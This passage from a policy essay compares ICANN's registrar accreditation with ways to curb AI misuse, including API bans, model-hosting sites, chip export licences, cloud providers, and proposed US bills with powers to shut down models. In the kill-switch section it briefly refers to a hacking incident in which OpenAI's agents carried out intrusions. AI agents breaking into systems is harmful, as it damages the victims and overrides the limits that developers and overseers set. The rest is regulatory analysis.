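Hosts have no accreditation for governments to withdraw, so governments have used sanctions instead. American sanctions freeze a company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. The US Treasury imposed them on Aeza Group, a Russian host, in July 2025 (*Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*).

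Officials later accused Aeza of rebranding and moving its infrastructure to front companies, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. The United States and Britain sanctioned one of these alleged fronts, Hypercore, on 19 November 2025, 141 days after the first sanctions on Aeza. On the same day, they and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host, which they accused of serving ransomware gangs. Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that the sanctions also covered three of Media Land's leaders and three affiliated businesses.

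Sanctions apply to named companies and people, so a host can escape them for a while under a new name. It can evade network blocks nearly as easily. Every large network has a number that other networks use to direct traffic to it, and some internet providers block criminals by that number. According to CISA, a bulletproof host can get a new number from an internet registry within two to five business days and move its IP addresses to it.

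Sanctions still do some harm to a host. Its leaders may find it harder to travel or use foreign banks, and law-abiding suppliers will avoid it. We can't tell from Aeza's move how many customers or suppliers it lost. But Aeza could clearly keep seeking business after the United States barred Americans from dealing with it, whereas a registrar without accreditation can't keep seeking business under .com.

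Police can stop a host more thoroughly if they can seize its machines. In November 2025 Dutch police seized about 250 servers belonging to a different bulletproof host, which they could not have done if the servers had been in a Russian data centre.

Hosting also has central registries, which assign network numbers, but they set no conditions on abuse, so they may give a new number to a host that is trying to escape a block. A central register is therefore not enough to prevent abuse. ICANN's system works because registrars need the register and have to accept conditions to use it.

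### What a removed registrar loses

When ICANN removed the registrar Trustname in 2026, Trustname lost the right to sell names under all generic endings at once. NetBeacon points out that this includes .com, .org, .top and any generic endings ICANN creates later. Trustname's owners can't get around this by renaming the company, because the new company would need its own accreditation. If they sold names as another registrar's reseller, that registrar would be responsible to ICANN for them.

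But they could still look for business under country endings, where ICANN's contracts don't apply. For years, for example, the Dutch company Freenom gave away names under five country endings, including .tk, and phishers used them heavily. ICANN could discipline Freenom's registrar over generic names but had no authority over the free ones. Freenom left the domain business in 2024 after settling a lawsuit with Meta.

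ICANN has limited authority over country-code domains, but abuse there can still be stopped. Each country-code domain has its own registry, which keeps a complete list of the names under it and can suspend any of them. A fraudster who leaves .com for a country-code domain is therefore still subject to a central registry, and depends on that registry being careless about abuse.

| Company | What it loses | What it can do next |
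|---|---|---|
| Registrar that loses accreditation | Every generic ending | Seek business under country endings |
| Host under American sanctions | American customers, suppliers and banks | Use a front company, a new network number or a data centre in another country |
| Customer banned by a model API provider | That provider's models | Use another provider, a reseller or an open-weight model |

### Internet providers in place of an accreditor

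CISA proposes that internet providers help police abusive hosts by agreeing on a code of conduct and writing it into the contracts under which they carry one another's traffic. A provider might block a host's malicious addresses for, say, 90 days, then ask the network responsible for them to confirm that it had removed the abusers. If it had not, the block would start again.

The guidance also suggests that internet providers could check customers by asking for a one-cent bank payment, or by having a new customer send the provider a verification code. Bulletproof hosts often use telephone numbers that can receive messages but not send them, so they would fail the second check even though they would pass the usual one, in which the company sends the code.

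This resembles ICANN's chain of contracts, but with many companies in ICANN's place. It is voluntary, and a host can stay online if just a few networks carry its traffic. Blocking a whole network can also cut off honest customers, because bulletproof hosts increasingly rent or steal machines from legitimate companies, including cloud providers, and mix their traffic with everyone else's. CISA therefore recommends recording the reason for each block and answering complaints quickly.

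Still, blocking helps even when only some companies do it. If internet providers serving a third of a country's households block the fraudster's server, the people in those households can't open his fake pages. Refusals by only some model API providers don't give this partial protection, because the fraudster can write all his messages with any one provider that accepts him.

Suppose n providers each independently refuse him with probability r. The chance that at least one of them serves him is

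1 − rⁿ

If ten providers each independently refuse a customer 90% of the time, he still has a 65% chance of finding one that accepts him. Warnings between providers would lower that chance, because one refusal would make others more likely, but they wouldn't stop him from running a model himself.

### The same request, somewhere else

A customer banned by OpenAI can try Anthropic or Google. He can also buy access through a reseller, which may not know about the ban, or rent a machine from a foreign cloud and run an open-weight model on it. Many companies also sell API access to open-weight models that they host, so he doesn't need to rent a machine. Those companies could have the same duties as any other model API provider, but no API provider can refuse a fraudster who downloads the model and runs it himself.

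Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been catching up with the best closed ones after about three months on average. The gap varies by ability, and the estimate relies on benchmarks, which may miss weaknesses that appear in long or unusual tasks.

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones makes no difference to a fraudster. Open-weight models have been able to write a convincing text message about a locked bank account for years, and the smaller ones run on a good laptop, so a ban delays him by an afternoon at most.

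Refusing a customer is more effective when that customer wants an ability that only the newest models have. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities prompted the US government's new interest in controlling releases. If open-weight models took six months to match Mythos, refusing dangerous customers during that time would let software companies repair many of the flaws it could find. After that, a refusal by Anthropic would achieve much less.

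The fact that abusers can move to another provider is not a reason to drop the duty to close their accounts. Criminals are often lazy or unskilled, and some will give up or make a mistake when they have to move. A provider that closes an account also stops helping with the crime. But because other abusers do move, the public benefits less than the number of closures suggests.

### Websites that distribute models

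Most people who download an open-weight model get it from a website such as Hugging Face. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale study three of these sites: Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in models that make images. They argue that models are unusually hard to moderate because a model can both contain objectionable material and be used as a tool for many purposes.

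These sites store files that their users upload, so they fit the European Union's definition of a hosting service far better than a model API does. If someone has trained a model to produce sexual images of a particular actress, she can report it with an exact link under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, and the site must consider her notice.

The site's staff may still find the decision difficult. They can't read a model as they would a web page. They can look at its description, its sample images and what people say about it, or run it to see what it produces. A model made to imitate one woman has few innocent uses, but a general image model might be equally useful to a designer and a harasser.

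Gorwa and Veale write that, short of removing a model, a site can require users to accept a licence that forbids certain uses, restrict who may download the model, or scan uploads automatically. They consider these measures useful but limited, and suggest that regulators could, with care, act through such sites.

Removing a model from a hosting site doesn't delete the copies that people have already downloaded. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to a language model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive political forum, but copies kept circulating elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. That July, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that users had put more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face.

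Unlike a suspended domain name, a model still works for everyone who saved a copy before the site removed it. Removal is useful anyway because it makes the model harder for others to find, but it achieves little unless it happens early.

### Export licences for chips

All these alternatives still require computers, so several proposals would control access to the computers themselves. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for large AI models, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. The US Department of Commerce decides which countries' buyers need a licence for the most advanced chips. This puts the department in a position a little like that of the .com registry, because there is no good substitute for what it controls.

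Export licensing resembles a registry's control over domain names only until the chips arrive. A registry can disable a name years after selling it, but the department can't switch off a chip by withdrawing a licence. Buyers in the United States don't need an export licence.

Export licences can carry conditions, as ICANN's accreditation does. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. One condition is that the buyer screen customers who would use the chips remotely. The department enforces this duty through its control over a scarce product, so it can reach foreign companies that no American regulator supervises directly. But the department would find it hard to inspect the screening in a Chinese data centre, and its main penalty would be to refuse the next shipment.

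Chips also reach buyers who have no licence. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He told them he had been unaware of it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

A foreign company can avoid export controls on chips by renting them and using them remotely. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use too, a stronger measure than the voluntary reports in the Cloud Security Act.

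Even a perfect system of chip licences would do little to stop bank fraud, because fraudsters can run a suitable model on ordinary equipment. Licences are better suited to slowing a government or company that needs thousands of advanced chips to train a very powerful model.

### Large clouds

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. The providers would secure the models and data on their machines, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, enforce rules by cutting off access. Unlike an export licence, a cloud provider's permission is needed for as long as the customer uses its machines, so the provider can withdraw it at any time.

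Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. That is a concentrated market by most standards, but well over a third of the spending still went to other companies, some of them in China. By contrast, a single registry lists every .com name. Synergy's figure covers all kinds of cloud services, so the market for renting AI chips may be more or less concentrated.

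If the three largest clouds refused the same customer, that customer could still rent a machine from a smaller one. The large clouds could have more effect by setting conditions for the model API providers that rent from them. A cloud might require each provider to accept abuse reports and search for linked accounts, as ICANN requires registrars to take responsibility for their resellers. A provider that lost its machines would lose its whole service, and moving a large model to another cloud can take time and money.

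Cloud companies would have a conflict of interest because they would be judging their rivals. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to AI models, and Google develops its own. By contrast, ICANN sells no domain names to the public, so it has no reason to remove a registrar to take its customers. Google runs its models on its own machines, so no outside cloud company could discipline it.

### Three bills for a federal regulator

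A government could pass a law requiring permission. Hashim and colleagues compare three American proposals that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act was the first. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the original version would have worked. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grew with the developer's size:

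- Every such developer would publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new model.
- Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also register with the government, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them continuously.

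*Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill would make the register public and require developers to disclose who ultimately owns them. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to a central register for AI, but it would list a few large developers, not their customers. It also wouldn't give anyone technical control, because a model still works if its developer hasn't registered. The government would have to find the developer and fine it up to $1 million per violation per day.

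Trahan has since revised the bill. It now sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the original, leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest to ICANN's system, where a company needs permission before it can start operating. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

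The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Developers would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how quickly a model's abilities grow. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of these measures would begin only after 18 months, a delay Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem.

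None of the three is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

All three proposals concern dangerous models rather than dangerous customers like the fraudster. The original FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fraudster's text messages would fall far below that threshold, and a model that is safe enough to release can still write them. To make a provider close his account, lawmakers would have to add duties like those in ICANN's contracts. The new regulator could then enforce these duties against the providers it already supervised.

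### Orders to shut down a model

The original FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

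A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and the Secretary could order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026), the sponsors cited the recent hacking incident involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a reason for the bill.

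Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the bill's revenue threshold at $500 million a year and its highest fine at $20 million a day. Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill in September, but senators did not expect it or two other AI bills to advance soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

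An order of this kind would work quickly on a model that runs only on its developer's machines. It might have stopped OpenAI's agents partway through their intrusions, if anyone in the government had known about them. But it would also cut off every honest customer. Customers of a removed registrar keep their domain names, whereas a business that has built its product on a suspended model would have to adapt its software to a different one.

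### An accreditor on ICANN's pattern

AI companies could set up an accreditor themselves. It would publish a short list of prohibited uses, require members to act on good evidence of those uses, inspect members' records and expel those that refused to comply. Members could adopt most of the duties in section 3.18 of the RAA without waiting for a law.

The scheme's weak point is that a model API provider could keep selling the same service after being expelled, unlike a registrar that loses its accreditation. It might also advertise its independence to customers whom members had refused. To make expulsion matter, an accreditor would need help from businesses that providers depend on, such as cloud companies, large corporate buyers, insurers or payment companies.

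Payment cards are an encouraging precedent. A shop that accepts cards has to follow the card industry's security rules. The card networks can impose these rules without a central register of shops, because shops want to be paid. Mastercard also keeps a list, known as MATCH, of merchants whose accounts banks have closed for reasons such as fraud. A bank must check the list before taking on a new merchant, and an entry normally stays on it for five years.

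MATCH lists only merchants that a bank has dropped, so it doesn't collect the names of all honest merchants. A similar list for AI would make it harder for a fraudster to switch providers, as long as he used the same identity or card. It would also repeat the first provider's mistakes. A firm like Belo, which Anthropic suspended apparently by mistake, could be refused by every provider at once, so the list would need a quick and independent appeal process.

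| Control point | Who grants permission | What withdrawal would stop | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN accreditation | ICANN | Sales of names under all generic endings | Sellers of country endings |
| Chip licences | US Department of Commerce | Future exports of advanced chips | Owners of chips already delivered, smugglers and, for now, many who rent |
| Large clouds | Each cloud company | The customer's use of that company's machines | Customers of other clouds and people with their own machines |
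| MONITOR Act | Approval under a regime run from the Department of Commerce | Release of a new advanced model | Users of existing, smaller or foreign open-weight models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody in advance; Homeland Security could order a shutdown | A model on machines its developer controls | Anyone with a downloaded copy |
| Voluntary accreditor | The accreditor | Whatever its partners agreed to withhold | Companies that don't need those partners |

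### Objections to a single control point

Anyone who can withdraw everyone's access to a model has a great deal of power, and the United States has already seen some of the risks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Department of Commerce applied export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after getting the government's approval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the result is in effect a licensing system.

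The think tank opposes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy. Because the administration did not publish its framework for reviewing new models, the think tank argues, officials could in principle favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election. The think tank does not allege that either has happened.

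Members of Congress from both parties raised the same concern in a letter asking which standards and evidence the department had relied on (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo). In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A registrar accused of ignoring phishing can at least read the contract and the definition of actionable evidence, whereas Anthropic had no comparable text to consult when it was subjected to a much harsher measure.

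Published rules, time limits and access to a court would reduce this danger. The original FRONTIER Act had all three and would have made its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That is much better than the use of export controls in June, but it would still depend on officials who follow court orders and judges who can assess technical evidence quickly.

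A regulator may also come to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors, so they may accept costly rules that keep out smaller competitors. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds limit that problem, but the largest developers would hire the organisations that assess them, and an assessor that depends on a few rich clients has a reason to be lenient. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report annually on whether the assessors remained independent. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry resisted the audits in an earlier draft, so at least some companies didn't expect such rules to benefit them.

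A new office could also be too weak to control anyone. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism of the bill. ICANN had a contract, a compliance department and public evidence, but still spent months dealing with one tiny registrar. A new regulator would face some of the richest companies in the world.

A strict system would probably harm open research most. University researchers use open-weight models because they can examine how the models work internally, alter them and repeat an experiment years later. They can't do that with a model behind an API, which its provider may change or withdraw. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so a law that required it to be able to do so might prevent it from publishing the weights. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would exempt universities and small companies, but many of them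 work with models that large companies have released.

An American ban on releasing weights would also leave foreign models available. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American researchers and fraudsters could still download them unless the government blocked the websites that carry them. Blocking those sites would require far more control over the internet than ICANN has ever had, and people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.
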